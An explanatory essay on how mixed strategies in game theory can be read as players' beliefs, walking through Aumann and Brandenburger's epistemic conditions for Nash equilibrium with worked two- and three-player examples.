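# Nash equilibrium without randomising players: beliefs about opponents and reflective oracles

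## What can a mixed strategy mean if nobody tosses a coin?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends partly on other people's choices. Its best-known concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Many simple games have no such equilibrium if every player must make one definite choice. The mathematician John Nash solved this by letting players assign probabilities to their choices, as if each tossed a weighted coin. Every finite game then has an equilibrium, but people who set prices or negotiate contracts rarely toss coins. Since the 1970s, game theorists have proposed several other interpretations of the probabilities.

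### The basic terms

A game in its simplest form consists of a list of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. An action is a definite choice, which textbooks often call a pure strategy. Each player chooses without seeing what the others have chosen.

Payoffs are numbers that represent a player's preferences. They need not be sums of money, and a generous player's payoff can include what other people receive. Standard theory also assumes that players rank uncertain prospects by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities (Nachbar 2023, *Game Theory Basics I*). Almost everything below depends on that assumption.

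A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's actions, such as heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. A definite action is the special case in which one probability is 1. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

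Nash (1950) proved in the two-page note *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. The proof assigns to each profile of mixed strategies the set of profiles that are best responses to it. This set is convex, so a blend of two best responses is also a best response. If a sequence of profiles and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the profiles. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some profile is a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium. Convexity requires probabilities, because there is nothing halfway between heads and tails unless players can mix them.

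### An uneven game of matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Row wants the sides to match, and Column wants them to differ. In the version below, Row gets 1 if both show heads, 1/2 if both show tails, and nothing on a mismatch. Column gets 1 on a mismatch and nothing on a match. Each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
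|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |

No pair of definite actions is stable. If both players show heads, Column would rather have shown tails. If Row shows heads and Column shows tails, Row would rather have shown tails and collected 1/2. If both show tails, Column would rather have shown heads. If Row shows tails and Column shows heads, Row would rather have shown heads.

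Let Row show heads with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*. Row's expected payoff is *q* from heads and (1 − *q*)/2 from tails, which are equal when *q* = 1/3. Column's is 1 − *p* from heads and *p* from tails, which are equal when *p* = 1/2. So if Row shows heads half the time and Column a third of the time, neither can gain by changing, and the pair is an equilibrium. Row's expected payoff is then 1/3 and Column's is 1/2.

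The game has no other equilibrium. If *q* were above 1/3, Row would always show heads, so Column would always show tails and *q* would be 0, a contradiction. If *q* were below 1/3, Row would always show tails, so Column would always show heads and *q* would be 1, again a contradiction. So *q* must be 1/3. This means that Column sometimes shows each side, which Column will do only if *p* is 1/2.

Each player's probabilities are determined by the other player's payoffs. Nachbar warns students that a common mistake is to do this calculation correctly and then assign the results to the wrong players. If Row gets any positive number *t* for matching tails, instead of 1/2, Column's probability of heads becomes *t*/(1 + *t*). That is 1/2 in the ordinary game, where *t* is 1, and 1/3 here, where *t* is 1/2. Row's own probability stays at 1/2 whatever *t* is. So halving Row's prize for matching tails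 doesn't change how often Row shows tails, which is peculiar if the probabilities describe a deliberate policy.

### Why would anyone mix in the right proportions?

Suppose Row is sure that Column shows heads with probability 1/3. Then heads, tails and any mixture of the two all bring Row 1/3 on average. In every mixed equilibrium, likewise, a player whom the theory requires to mix gains nothing by mixing. The expected payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions in it, so the mixture can be a best response only if each of those actions is a best response by itself.

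The exact proportions matter only to the opponent. If Row favoured heads and Column found out, Column would show tails every time. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, observed that a player in equilibrium has to randomise only to keep the others from deviating: "for himself, randomizing is unnecessary." But Row cares only about Row's own payoff, and Column has to choose without seeing Row's choice, so Row has no reason to keep Column indifferent.

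John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave the classical defence of tossing a coin, which is that it stops the opponent from finding out what the player will do. People do sometimes randomise for this reason. Nachbar cites a report that a captain of the submarine USS Lapon used dice to time the sharp turns that reveal a pursuer. The defence works best in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that it is much less convincing where players want to coordinate, since they would do better to reveal their choices.

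Even in the uneven game, where the players' interests are almost as opposed as in a zero-sum game, playing safe doesn't produce the equilibrium probabilities. If Row shows heads a third of the time, Row's expected payoff is 1/3 whatever Column does. The equilibrium mixture, with heads half the time, gives Row only 1/4 if Column always shows tails, so a cautious Row who could randomise would do better not to use it.

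Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, add that people who randomise usually want to influence somebody. Tax authorities audit at random and want taxpayers to know it, and they are not indifferent between audit rates. A mixed equilibrium of a simultaneous-move game leaves out that motive. These arguments don't rule out coin tossing, but they make it a poor general account of what the probabilities are.

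### Other places to put the probabilities

One alternative is to read a mixed strategy as describing a population instead of a single player. If many people play in Row's position against strangers, half of them may always show heads and half always tails, and *p* = 1/2 is then a frequency in the population. This reading suits animals and large anonymous markets better than two particular people who meet once.

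In 1973 the economist Harsanyi showed how the probabilities could come from small private differences in payoffs. Suppose that each player receives a small bonus or penalty for showing heads, equally likely to be any value between −0.1 and 0.1, and that only that player knows its value. Row's best policy is then to show heads unless the value is below about −0.003, and Column's is to show heads only if it is above about 0.033. Neither player randomises, and except in rare exact ties each has a single best action. Yet anyone who cannot see these values will expect heads from Row about 52 per cent of the time and from Column about 34 per cent. As the range of values shrinks towards zero, these figures approach 1/2 and 1/3, the equilibrium probabilities in the original game. Harsanyi proved that almost all mixed equilibria are limits of this kind, a result now called purification. To accept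 this as an explanation of mixed strategies, one has to believe that the private payoff differences exist. Osborne and Rubinstein raise a similar worry about a related idea, in which players act on private signals that have no bearing on their payoffs. They remark that if a manager's decisions depend on breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium.

Aumann's interpretation drops the pulls but keeps each player's ignorance of what the other will do. Row knows which side Row will show, but Column doesn't, and the 1/2 is the probability that Column gives to Row's showing heads. Likewise, the 1/3 is Row's belief about Column. A mixed equilibrium is then a pair of beliefs in which every action that one player gives some probability is a best response for the other, given the other's own belief. It now seems natural that Row's payoffs determine the probability attached to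 Column's action, because the 1/3 is the only belief about Column that leaves Row indifferent between heads and tails. The indifference puzzle also goes away, because neither player has to mix.

Osborne and Rubinstein object that an equilibrium in beliefs predicts very little about behaviour, only that each player takes some action that is best given those beliefs. In the uneven game, all four cells of the table are consistent with that prediction. A theorist therefore learns almost nothing about what Row and Column will do, but a good deal about what they can consistently expect of each other.

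A newer proposal places the randomness in a device that the players consult. In *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), the players are computer programs that need to predict one another. They query a shared "oracle", which answers some questions at random. A program that acts on a random answer behaves randomly itself, without having to choose to randomise.

### How the belief reading took shape

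According to Aumann, Harsanyi was the first to break away from explicit randomisation. In 1979 Armbruster and Böge analysed two-player games in terms of players' beliefs, and Aumann's 1987 paper stated the idea most plainly. The motive was partly philosophical. Followers of the statistician Leonard Savage held that a rational person can attach a probability to anything uncertain, and Aumann saw no reason to make an exception for the choices of other rational people.

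Kadane and Larkey argued in 1982 that once players hold beliefs and act on them, theory cannot determine what those beliefs will be, and one must ask psychologists. Aumann replied that a rational player has to consider how the others are reasoning about that player, which restricts what anyone can believe. His own theorem, however, led to correlated equilibrium, a broader notion than Nash's that allows the players' actions to be statistically linked. From this point of view he found mixed Nash equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural", because they require players to act as if everyone's beliefs about everyone else were known to all.

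Tan and Werlang showed in 1988 that in two-player games, if payoffs, beliefs and rationality are all common knowledge, the beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. Brandenburger and Dekel developed the result the following year. Most people now cite the version in Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), which relies on weaker assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specialists have widely adopted the reading of mixed strategies as beliefs since about that time.

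### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

Rationality alone will not lead Row to the figure of 1/3. Row can rationally think that Column is equally likely to show either side, and would then have a good reason to show heads. If anything singles out the equilibrium beliefs, it must be what the players know about each other. That knowledge can be mutual or common. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

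Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car from a salesman who uses statistics on how customers bargain to form an expectation of how she will behave. Suppose the statistics suggest that three customers in ten walk away from a first offer. If she has seen the same statistics, they both know what he expects of her, so his expectation is mutual knowledge. But he may not know that she has seen them, in which case he will not allow for her using them against him. If they instead read the figure together on his screen, each watching the other read, his expectation becomes common knowledge. Reading it together changes what each can take for granted about the other, but teaches neither of them anything new about how customers bargain.

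Aumann and Brandenburger proved that mutual knowledge is enough for Nash equilibrium when there are two players. With three or more, the players' beliefs about one another's actions must be common knowledge. For years game theorists had written as though equilibrium depended on common knowledge, usually of the strategies or of the players' rationality. Aumann and Brandenburger list more than a dozen publications that suggest such a connection, including one by each of them.

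## When do two players' beliefs about each other form a Nash equilibrium?

Proving a theorem about statements such as "Row knows that Column is rational" requires giving them an exact meaning. In ordinary English, statements about beliefs about beliefs are hard to follow, and it is easy to make unintended assumptions. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore describe the players with a model called a belief system, in which every such statement is either true or false.

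### Belief systems

For given players and actions, a belief system specifies a set of possible types for each player. A type fully describes a player at the moment of choice. It consists of an action, a payoff function and a "theory", which is a probability distribution over the other player's types. A state is a combination of one type for each player, so it determines what both players do, want and believe. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which Column shows heads.

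If Row's type is *s*, the probability that Row gives to an event is the sum of the theory's probabilities for all of Column's types *t* such that the state (*s*, *t*) belongs to the event. Row's conjecture φ consists of the probabilities φ(*b*) that Row gives to each of Column's actions *b*. Row is rational at a state if Row's action *a* maximises the sum of φ(*b*) × *g*(*a*, *b*) over all *b*, where *g* is Row's payoff function. Row knows an event if Row gives it probability 1. The same definitions apply to Column.

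Column's types have theories too, so Row's theory also determines what Row believes about Column's beliefs, what Row believes about Column's beliefs about Row's beliefs, and so on. A small table can therefore represent an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. Conversely, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that a belief system can represent any coherent hierarchy, although it may need infinitely many types. The theorems below also hold for infinite systems.

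Knowledge in this sense can be mistaken. For example, Row can assign probability 1 to Column showing heads when Column is about to show tails. But Row can't be mistaken about Row's own type, because Row's theory concerns only Column and the calculation above uses only states that contain Row's actual type. Row therefore always knows Row's own action, payoff function and beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger consider this natural for actions because they treat an action as a conscious choice.

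Harsanyi introduced types in 1967–68 to study games in which players are unsure of one another's payoffs, and his types did not include an action. Some readers have objected that including the action leaves players no freedom, because the state already fixes what they do. Aumann and Brandenburger reply that players may do whatever they like, but if Row had acted differently, the state would have been different. A belief system is a language for describing players. It doesn't prescribe what they should do or assume that they are rational, so a type that chooses foolishly is as admissible as any other.

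### Players who know each other's actions

The simplest result in this language concerns definite actions, and Aumann and Brandenburger call it a preliminary observation. If, at some state, all players are rational and know that the combination of actions is *a*, then *a* is a Nash equilibrium of the game they are playing. The proof starts from the fact that each player knows their own action, so each part of *a* must be what that player actually does. Each player also assigns probability 1 to the others doing their parts. A rational player chooses a best response to that belief, so every part of *a* is a best response to the rest.

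The players must all know the same combination. For example, in a coordination game, both players might want to match, but one way of matching has a higher payoff than the other.

| | Column chooses c | Column chooses d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a case in which Row is certain that Column will choose d, while Column is certain that Row will choose C. Both rationally choose their best responses, D for Row and c for Column, but their beliefs about each other are wrong and they both get nothing.

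The observation requires little beyond knowledge of the actions. Players don't have to know that the others are rational or what the others' payoffs are. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a belief system for the coordination game. Row has three types, one that chooses C and two that choose D, and Column has corresponding types. Everyone has the payoffs in the table above. The next table gives a common prior, a single distribution from which both players' beliefs follow once each learns their own type.

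| | Column's type c1 | Column's type d1 | Column's type d2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row's type C1** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **Row's type D1** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **Row's type D2** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Row's beliefs are the entries in the line for Row's type, scaled up to add to 1. Column's beliefs come from the columns in the same way. At the state (D2, d2), Row thinks Column's type is equally likely to be d1 or d2. Both types choose d, so Row knows Column will choose d. Column likewise knows Row will choose D. Each is choosing a best response, and (D, d) is an equilibrium, although both players would prefer (C, c).

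The players' actions are mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, because Row doesn't know that Column knows what Row will do. Row gives probability 1/2 to Column's being of type d1, and a Column of that type would think Row equally likely to choose C or D. Row doesn't know that Column is rational either, since a Column of type d1 chooses d despite expecting 1 from c and only 1/2 from d. Column has the same doubt about Row, who might be of type D1. Both players are in fact rational at (D2, d2), but each gives the other at most a 1/2 chance of being rational.

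In uneven matching pennies, where the prizes for matching heads and matching tails differ, no pair of actions is an equilibrium. So if both players are rational, at least one must be unsure or mistaken about what the other will do. For their beliefs to be in equilibrium, the players must know something other than each other's actions.

### Theorem A

Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem A instead assumes that the players know each other's conjectures. With two players, a conjecture has the same mathematical form as a mixed strategy of the opponent. Let φ₁ be a possible conjecture of Row about Column, and φ₂ a possible conjecture of Column about Row. If at some state both players know that the game is *g*, that both are rational, and that their conjectures are φ₁ and φ₂, then (φ₂, φ₁) is a Nash equilibrium of *g*. The order is reversed because Column's conjecture about Row takes the place of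 Row's mixed strategy, and vice versa.

The first step of the proof is to show that φ₁ and φ₂ are the players' actual conjectures. This needs proof because players can give probability 1 to something false. Suppose Row assigns probability 1/3 to Column showing heads. Row does so at every state that contains Row's actual type, and Row gives those states a total probability of 1. Row therefore knows that it assigns 1/3 and can't also know that it assigns 1/2. So if both players know that the conjectures are φ₁ and φ₂, Row's must be φ₁ and Column's must be φ₂.

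Now take any action *b* of Column's to which Row gives positive probability, say 1/3. Row also gives probability 1 to each of three things: Column is rational, has the conjecture φ₂, and has the payoffs of *g*. Since Row gives probability 0 to any of these failing, Row must give probability 1/3 to all three being true while Column chooses *b*, so there is at least one state where this happens. At that state, *b* is a best response to φ₂, because a rational Column with that conjecture and those payoffs chooses it. Whether *b* is a best response to φ₂ depends only on φ₂ and the payoffs of *g*, so it doesn't vary from state to state.

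Every action that φ₁ gives positive probability is therefore a best response to φ₂. A mixture of best responses is also a best response, so φ₁, treated as a mixed strategy for Column, is a best response to φ₂. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that φ₂ is a best response to φ₁, so the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

Uneven matching pennies has only one equilibrium. The theorem therefore implies that if Row and Column know the game, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures, Row must assign probability 1/3 to Column showing heads, and Column must assign probability 1/2 to Row showing heads.

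The proof uses only what each player knows about the other. Mutual knowledge of rationality, taken literally, also requires each player to know that they themselves are rational, but the proof doesn't need this. Suppose that in the coordination game each player is certain that the other will choose the better-paid action, knows that the other is equally certain, and thinks the other is rational. If Row then chooses D by mistake, the conjectures still form the equilibrium (C, c).

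The proof does not need common knowledge either. It might seem necessary if Row plays a part in the equilibrium because Column does, Column does so because Row does, and so on forever. Aumann and Brandenburger admit that this regress sounds related to common knowledge, but they call the connection, if there is one, "murky". To show that Column's possible actions are best responses, it is enough that Row knows Column's conjecture, payoffs and rationality. Column need not know that Row knows them. Both players can work out that their conjectures form an equilibrium, since they know the game and the conjectures, but neither has to know that the other knows this.

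### Why rationality and payoffs must be known

The preliminary observation required the players to be rational, but didn't require them to know this about each other. Theorem A fails without this knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger remark that examples can show this, and a very small version of uneven matching pennies is enough.

Suppose Row has a single type, which shows heads, and Column has two types, one that shows heads and one that shows tails. Row thinks Column's two types are equally likely, so Row expects 1/2 from heads and 1/4 from tails, and showing heads is rational. Both types of Column are certain that Row will show heads, since Row has only one type. At the state where Column shows tails, Column is rational too, because Column wants a mismatch. The game and the two conjectures are the same at both states, so they are common knowledge. Yet the conjectures are not an equilibrium,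 because Row gives probability 1/2 to Column showing heads, which is a bad response when Column is certain that Row will show heads.

The argument fails because Row thinks that Column may be irrational. In the proof, Row's probabilities guaranteed a state at which Column chooses *b* and is rational. In this example, Column is irrational at the only state where Column shows heads.

A small change to the example makes both players rational, but Row no longer knows Column's payoffs. Suppose the type of Column who shows heads gets 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so that heads is the right choice for that type. Rationality is now common knowledge, and the conjectures are the same as before. At the state in which Column shows tails, the players are in fact playing uneven matching pennies, and their conjectures are still not an equilibrium of that game. Someone watching them play could not tell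 the two examples apart, since they differ only in why Column would have shown heads.

### Beliefs in equilibrium, actions out of equilibrium

Even when Theorem A applies to a belief system, the actions can be out of equilibrium at every state. In one example, each player of uneven matching pennies has two types, one for each side of the coin, and the common prior is as follows.

| | Column's type shows heads | Column's type shows tails |
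|---|---|---|
| **Row's type shows heads** | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **Row's type shows tails** | 1/6 | 1/3 |

In both lines, the second entry is twice the first, so Row believes that Column shows heads with probability 1/3, whichever side Row shows. The two entries in each column are equal, so Column always believes that Row shows heads with probability 1/2. These equilibrium beliefs leave both players indifferent between heads and tails, which makes every type rational. Because the game, the conjectures and the players' rationality are the same in every state, they are all common knowledge, which is more than Theorem A requires.

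Each player still takes a definite action in each state, and none of the four action pairs is an equilibrium. After every round, exactly one player wishes they had chosen differently, although neither made a mistake given what they believed beforehand.

When the players know each other's actions, as at (D2, d2) in the coordination game, each does what the other expects, so the actions and the conjectures are both in equilibrium. When the players are unsure of each other's actions, only the conjectures need to be in equilibrium.

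The gap can arise even when the players' interests are aligned, as in the coordination game. That game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses the better-paid action with probability 1/3 and either action has an expected payoff of 2/3. Suppose Row and Column hold these beliefs about each other, and their common prior is again the product of the probabilities. They fail to match with probability 4/9 and get nothing, even though both want to match and each knows exactly what the other believes. With probability 5/9 they reach one of the two equilibria in actions, but only by luck.

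For two players, one can discard the prior and keep only each type's beliefs, because neither the statement nor the proof of Theorem A refers to a prior. There is then no need to treat the prior as a chance device that picks the state, which would amount to tossing the coin after all. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, emphasise that the common prior becomes necessary only with three or more players. With two, Row may show heads for any reason or none, so long as Column assigns heads probability 1/2.

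### Every equilibrium can arise in this way

The four-state table follows a general recipe, which Aumann and Brandenburger use to prove a converse to Theorem A. They start with any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game and give each player one type for each action that has positive probability in it. Every type has the game's payoffs, and its theory is the other player's equilibrium mixture. Each type's action is then a best response to its theory, and the conjectures are the same at every state, so the theorem's assumptions hold throughout. If each player's equilibrium strategy is a single action, one type per player is enough.

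The assumptions therefore imply nothing beyond Nash equilibrium, so they don't help to choose among equilibria. The coordination game has a good equilibrium, a bad one and a mixed one. Rational players who know the game and each other's conjectures can hold the beliefs that correspond to any of the three, so this knowledge doesn't guarantee that Row and Column will play (C, c).

The assumptions are also not necessary. Players can "blunder into" an equilibrium, as Aumann and Brandenburger put it, without knowing much about anything. Row might guess that Column shows heads a third of the time, and Column might guess that Row is equally likely to show either side. Their beliefs would then be in equilibrium even if neither had any idea what the other believed.

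We get closer to a full equivalence if we assume from the start that the players know each other's payoffs and conjectures. Each player then knows that the other is rational exactly when the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Theorem A shows that this knowledge of rationality implies equilibrium. Conversely, if the conjectures form an equilibrium, Row gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses to Column's conjecture. Row knows that conjecture, so Row must be certain that Column will choose rationally. Aumann and Brandenburger mention such an equivalence in a footnote, but find the converse less interesting because mutual knowledge of rationality is a weaker conclusion than common knowledge of it.

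### Earlier results that assumed common knowledge

Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, had already proved a two-player theorem with a similar conclusion, and they credited its main part to Armbruster and Böge. They worked directly with infinite hierarchies of beliefs. In their terms, Row "knows" Column if Row gives probability 1 to Column's entire actual hierarchy. Their theorem assumes that each player knows the other in this sense and that rationality is common knowledge.

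Aumann and Brandenburger point out that if each player knows the other's entire hierarchy of beliefs, their conjectures are common knowledge. But the proof in the 1988 paper relies only on each player thinking the other is rational and knowing the other's beliefs about actions. Theorem A improves on the earlier result mainly by dropping the assumption about deeper levels of the hierarchy, which the proof didn't use, rather than by introducing a new argument.

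Tan and Werlang also examined the traditional case for Nash equilibrium, that a theory of games can't remain valid once it is widely known unless it recommends an equilibrium. They showed that if a theory predicts one definite action for each player, and both the theory and the players' rationality are common knowledge, the prediction must be an equilibrium. The proof needs only a few layers of this knowledge. It needs more than Aumann and Brandenburger's preliminary observation does because it starts from a single player's beliefs. To show that Row's own predicted action is a best response, Tan and Werlang have to ask what Row thinks Column thinks about Row. Aumann and Brandenburger consider all the players at once and can simply assume that each is rational.

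Another theorem in the 1988 paper seems not to require knowledge of the opponent's beliefs. It relies on exchangeability, which means that if Row thinks Column might take a certain action and might hold a certain set of beliefs, Row must also think the two could occur together. Suppose that exchangeability and rationality are common knowledge, and that every set of beliefs Row thinks Column might hold includes the possibility that Row is as Row really is. Then Row's belief about Column is one half of a Nash equilibrium.

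Tan and Werlang concede that exchangeability is a strong assumption. In uneven matching pennies, it implies most of the knowledge about conjectures that it was meant to replace. If Row thinks that Column might show either side, then both sides must be best responses under every set of beliefs that Row thinks Column might hold. Both sides are best responses for Column only if Column believes that Row shows heads with probability 1/2, so Row knows Column's conjecture.

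Brandenburger and Dekel took up the two-player theorem in *The Role of Common Knowledge Assumptions in Game Theory* (1989). They found that, for two players, Nash equilibrium and common knowledge of rationality are equivalent if the payoffs and conjectures are common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of an accepted convention, such as driving on the right. Everyone knows what everyone expects, so the convention is a Nash equilibrium if and only if it is common knowledge that everyone is acting rationally. Theorem A is more useful when expectations are less widely known.

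### How could one player know another's beliefs?

Aumann and Brandenburger use their car-buyer example to show how one player can know another's beliefs, even though it may seem harder to find out what people think than what they will do. The buyer has seen the statistics from which the salesman forms his expectation of her. They have in mind well-defined groups such as insurers and their customers, or buyers and sellers generally, but add that they "don't want to make too much of" the story.

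The caution is justified, because the story makes knowledge of a conjecture believable but not all of Theorem A's assumptions together. The salesman must also know what the buyer expects of him, which he might if she relied on a published survey of dealers' tactics that he had read too. Each must also know the other's payoffs, but people who haggle over a car usually try to hide how badly they want it.

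Critics of Nash equilibrium have asked more generally how players who choose simultaneously could come to have correct beliefs about each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tan and Werlang were among the first to raise this question. One answer is that the beliefs come from outside the game, from a shared history or culture. This is plausible for a convention such as driving on the right, but much less plausible for two strangers who play uneven matching pennies once.

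Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that the assumptions behind theorems of this kind are often too strong to justify equilibrium. They think equilibrium can't arise from strategic reasoning alone, and that theories of learning may explain it better. The belief systems above partly support their view, because Row and Column have matching beliefs from the start and don't reach them by reasoning.

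## Why do three or more players need stronger assumptions?

Theorem A works because, with two players, a conjecture has the same form as a mixed strategy. With three players, each conjecture is a distribution over pairs of actions, one for each opponent, but an equilibrium consists of a separate mixed strategy for each player. The conjectures may fail to yield such strategies because two players disagree about the third, or because one player thinks the other two players' actions are correlated.

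Both problems can arise in a game from Aumann and Brandenburger. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, in which she gets 1 if the coins match and he gets 1 if they don't. A third player, Matt, cannot affect their payoffs. He can choose W, which pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise, or E, which pays him 2 either way. Each cell below gives the payoffs of Rowena, Colin and Matt in that order.

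| | Colin heads, Matt W | Colin tails, Matt W | Colin heads, Matt E | Colin tails, Matt E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rowena heads** | 1, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| **Rowena tails** | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

In the game's only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time, so their coins match with probability 1/2. Matt then expects 3/2 from W and 2 from E, so he chooses E.

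### Disagreement and correlation

Suppose Colin thinks Rowena is equally likely to show either side, but Matt thinks she will show heads with probability 3/4. All other beliefs are as in the equilibrium. Rowena and Colin are indifferent between heads and tails, and Matt still thinks a match has probability 1/2, so all three can be rational. All of this could even be common knowledge. Rowena's mixed strategy is supposed to represent what the others believe about her, but Colin and Matt disagree. Using Colin's belief as her strategy gives the equilibrium, but using Matt's does not, because Colin would always show tails if he thought Rowena was more likely to show heads.

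Now suppose everyone agrees that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails. This still doesn't determine how likely Matt thinks a match is. If he gives probability *c* to both showing heads, he must also give *c* to both showing tails, and 1/2 − *c* to each kind of mismatch. A match then has probability 2*c*, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Matt expects 6*c* from W, so he prefers W to E whenever *c* is above 1/3. If he thought the two coins were independent, *c* would be 1/4.

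Matt can think the coins are correlated without suspecting collusion. He might believe that Rowena and Colin had the same teacher, who told them both to favour the same side, without knowing which side it was. If he thinks each follows the advice nine times in ten, independently of the other, he will expect a match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent. His expected payoff from W is then 2.46. *Correlated-belief equilibrium* (Tsakas, 2016) describes two sources of such beliefs. A player may think that the opponents use a common device to coordinate their actions, or that the opponents' own beliefs are correlated.

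In Tsakas's example, Ann has to choose between L and R. If Bob and Carol each choose independently between their two actions with equal probability, Ann expects 1/2 from L and 1 from R. But suppose she is certain that they will choose either A and C or B and D, with equal probability. Her conjecture about each of them is unchanged, but L is now a best response. L can therefore be rational given what she believes, even though R would be better if Bob and Carol chose independently with the same individual probabilities.

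Part of the proof of Theorem A holds for any number of players. If the game, the players' rationality and their conjectures are mutual knowledge, any action that Rowena thinks Matt might take is a best response to Matt's conjecture. For an equilibrium, that action must be a best response to the separate mixed strategies of Rowena and Colin. These two conditions can differ with three players, so Theorem B adds assumptions that make them coincide.

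### Theorem B

Let *g* be a game and φ a list of conjectures, one for each player. Theorem B assumes that the players have a common prior, and that this prior gives positive probability to the following three things being true together:

- The players mutually know that the game is *g*.
- They mutually know that all of them are rational.
- It is common knowledge that their conjectures are those in φ.

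Then, for each player *j*, all the other players have the same individual conjecture σⱼ about *j*, and the mixed strategies σ₁, …, σₙ form a Nash equilibrium of *g*.

With three or more players, the players must also have a common prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge instead of mutual knowledge as in Theorem A. The game and the players' rationality still need only be mutual knowledge.

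Each conjecture in φ covers the other players' actions jointly, so it includes any correlation between them. The car buyer and the salesman needed to read only one figure together on his screen. For Rowena, Colin and Matt, the screen would have to show the probability each of them assigns to every pair of actions by the other two.

### The proof

The proof first shows that the players' conjectures agree and are free of correlation. It then finishes the same way as the proof of Theorem A.

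Let *P* be the common prior and *F* the event that the conjectures φ are common knowledge. Since *F* has positive probability, we can define *Q* as the probabilities *P* gives to combinations of actions, conditional on *F*. Whenever *F* holds, every player knows that it holds, because everyone knows what is common knowledge. As in the proof of Theorem A, each player's actual conjecture is then the one in φ.

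Rowena may have several types at the states in *F* where she shows heads, but they all have the same conjecture. Suppose it gives probability 1/4 to Colin showing heads while Matt chooses W. Since each type's beliefs come from the common prior, the states in which Colin shows heads and Matt chooses W make up a quarter of each type's prior probability, and therefore a quarter of the total for all these types. If Rowena shows heads with probability 1/3 given *F*, then the probability given *F* that she and Colin both show heads and Matt chooses W is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

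In general, let *a*ᵢ be an action of player *i* and *a*₋ᵢ a combination of actions by all the others. The same reasoning gives

*Q*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) = *Q*(*a*ᵢ) × φᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ).

Adding this up over all of player *i*'s actions gives *Q*(*a*₋ᵢ) = φᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ). In other words, player *i*'s conjecture is exactly the probability that *Q* gives to the others' actions. Substituting this into the first equation gives

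*Q*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) = *Q*(*a*ᵢ) × *Q*(*a*₋ᵢ),

so each player's action is independent of what the others do, given *F*.

Colin's and Matt's conjectures about Rowena agree because both equal the probabilities that *Q* gives to her actions. Aumann (1976) had proved a closely related theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* about any two people with the same prior. If their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have different information.

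The correlation also disappears, because Colin's action is independent of the pair of actions taken by Rowena and Matt, and so of Matt's action alone. Rowena's conjecture about Colin and Matt is therefore the product of two distributions, σ for Colin and σ for Matt. The same holds for the other players' conjectures, and the argument extends to more than three players by adding one player at a time.

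Only the last step uses rationality and payoffs. At a state where all the assumptions hold, as in Theorem A, any action to which someone's conjecture gives positive probability is a best response to the conjecture of the player who would take it. That player's conjecture is now the product of the other players' mixed strategies. Every action that σⱼ gives positive probability is therefore a best response to the other σs, so the σs form a Nash equilibrium.

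The earlier steps don't depend on payoffs, so even players who choose foolishly must agree and treat their opponents as independent if they have a common prior and common knowledge of their conjectures. Without mutual knowledge of rationality, though, these beliefs need not form an equilibrium. We can show this by adding a third player who has only one action to the earlier example, in which the players had a common prior and Row thought that Column might be irrational.

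As with two players, every equilibrium can arise under the theorem's assumptions. In Matt's game, the same construction gives four equally likely states, one for each outcome of the two coin flips, and Matt chooses E in all of them.

### Why a player's own action carries no news

The proof takes into account what Rowena's action reveals about Colin and Matt. She can't influence them, but her choice may depend on something she has learned, and that information may also be evidence about what they will do. If so, anyone who learned her action would have reason to revise their expectations of the other two.

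Common knowledge of the conjectures rules this out. If Rowena expected different things of Colin and Matt when she showed heads than when she showed tails, anyone unsure which side she would show would also be unsure what she expected, and her conjecture would not be common knowledge. So her conjecture must be the same whichever side she shows. An observer who started with the common prior, and knew only that the conjectures were common knowledge, would therefore learn nothing about Colin or Matt from seeing Rowena's coin.

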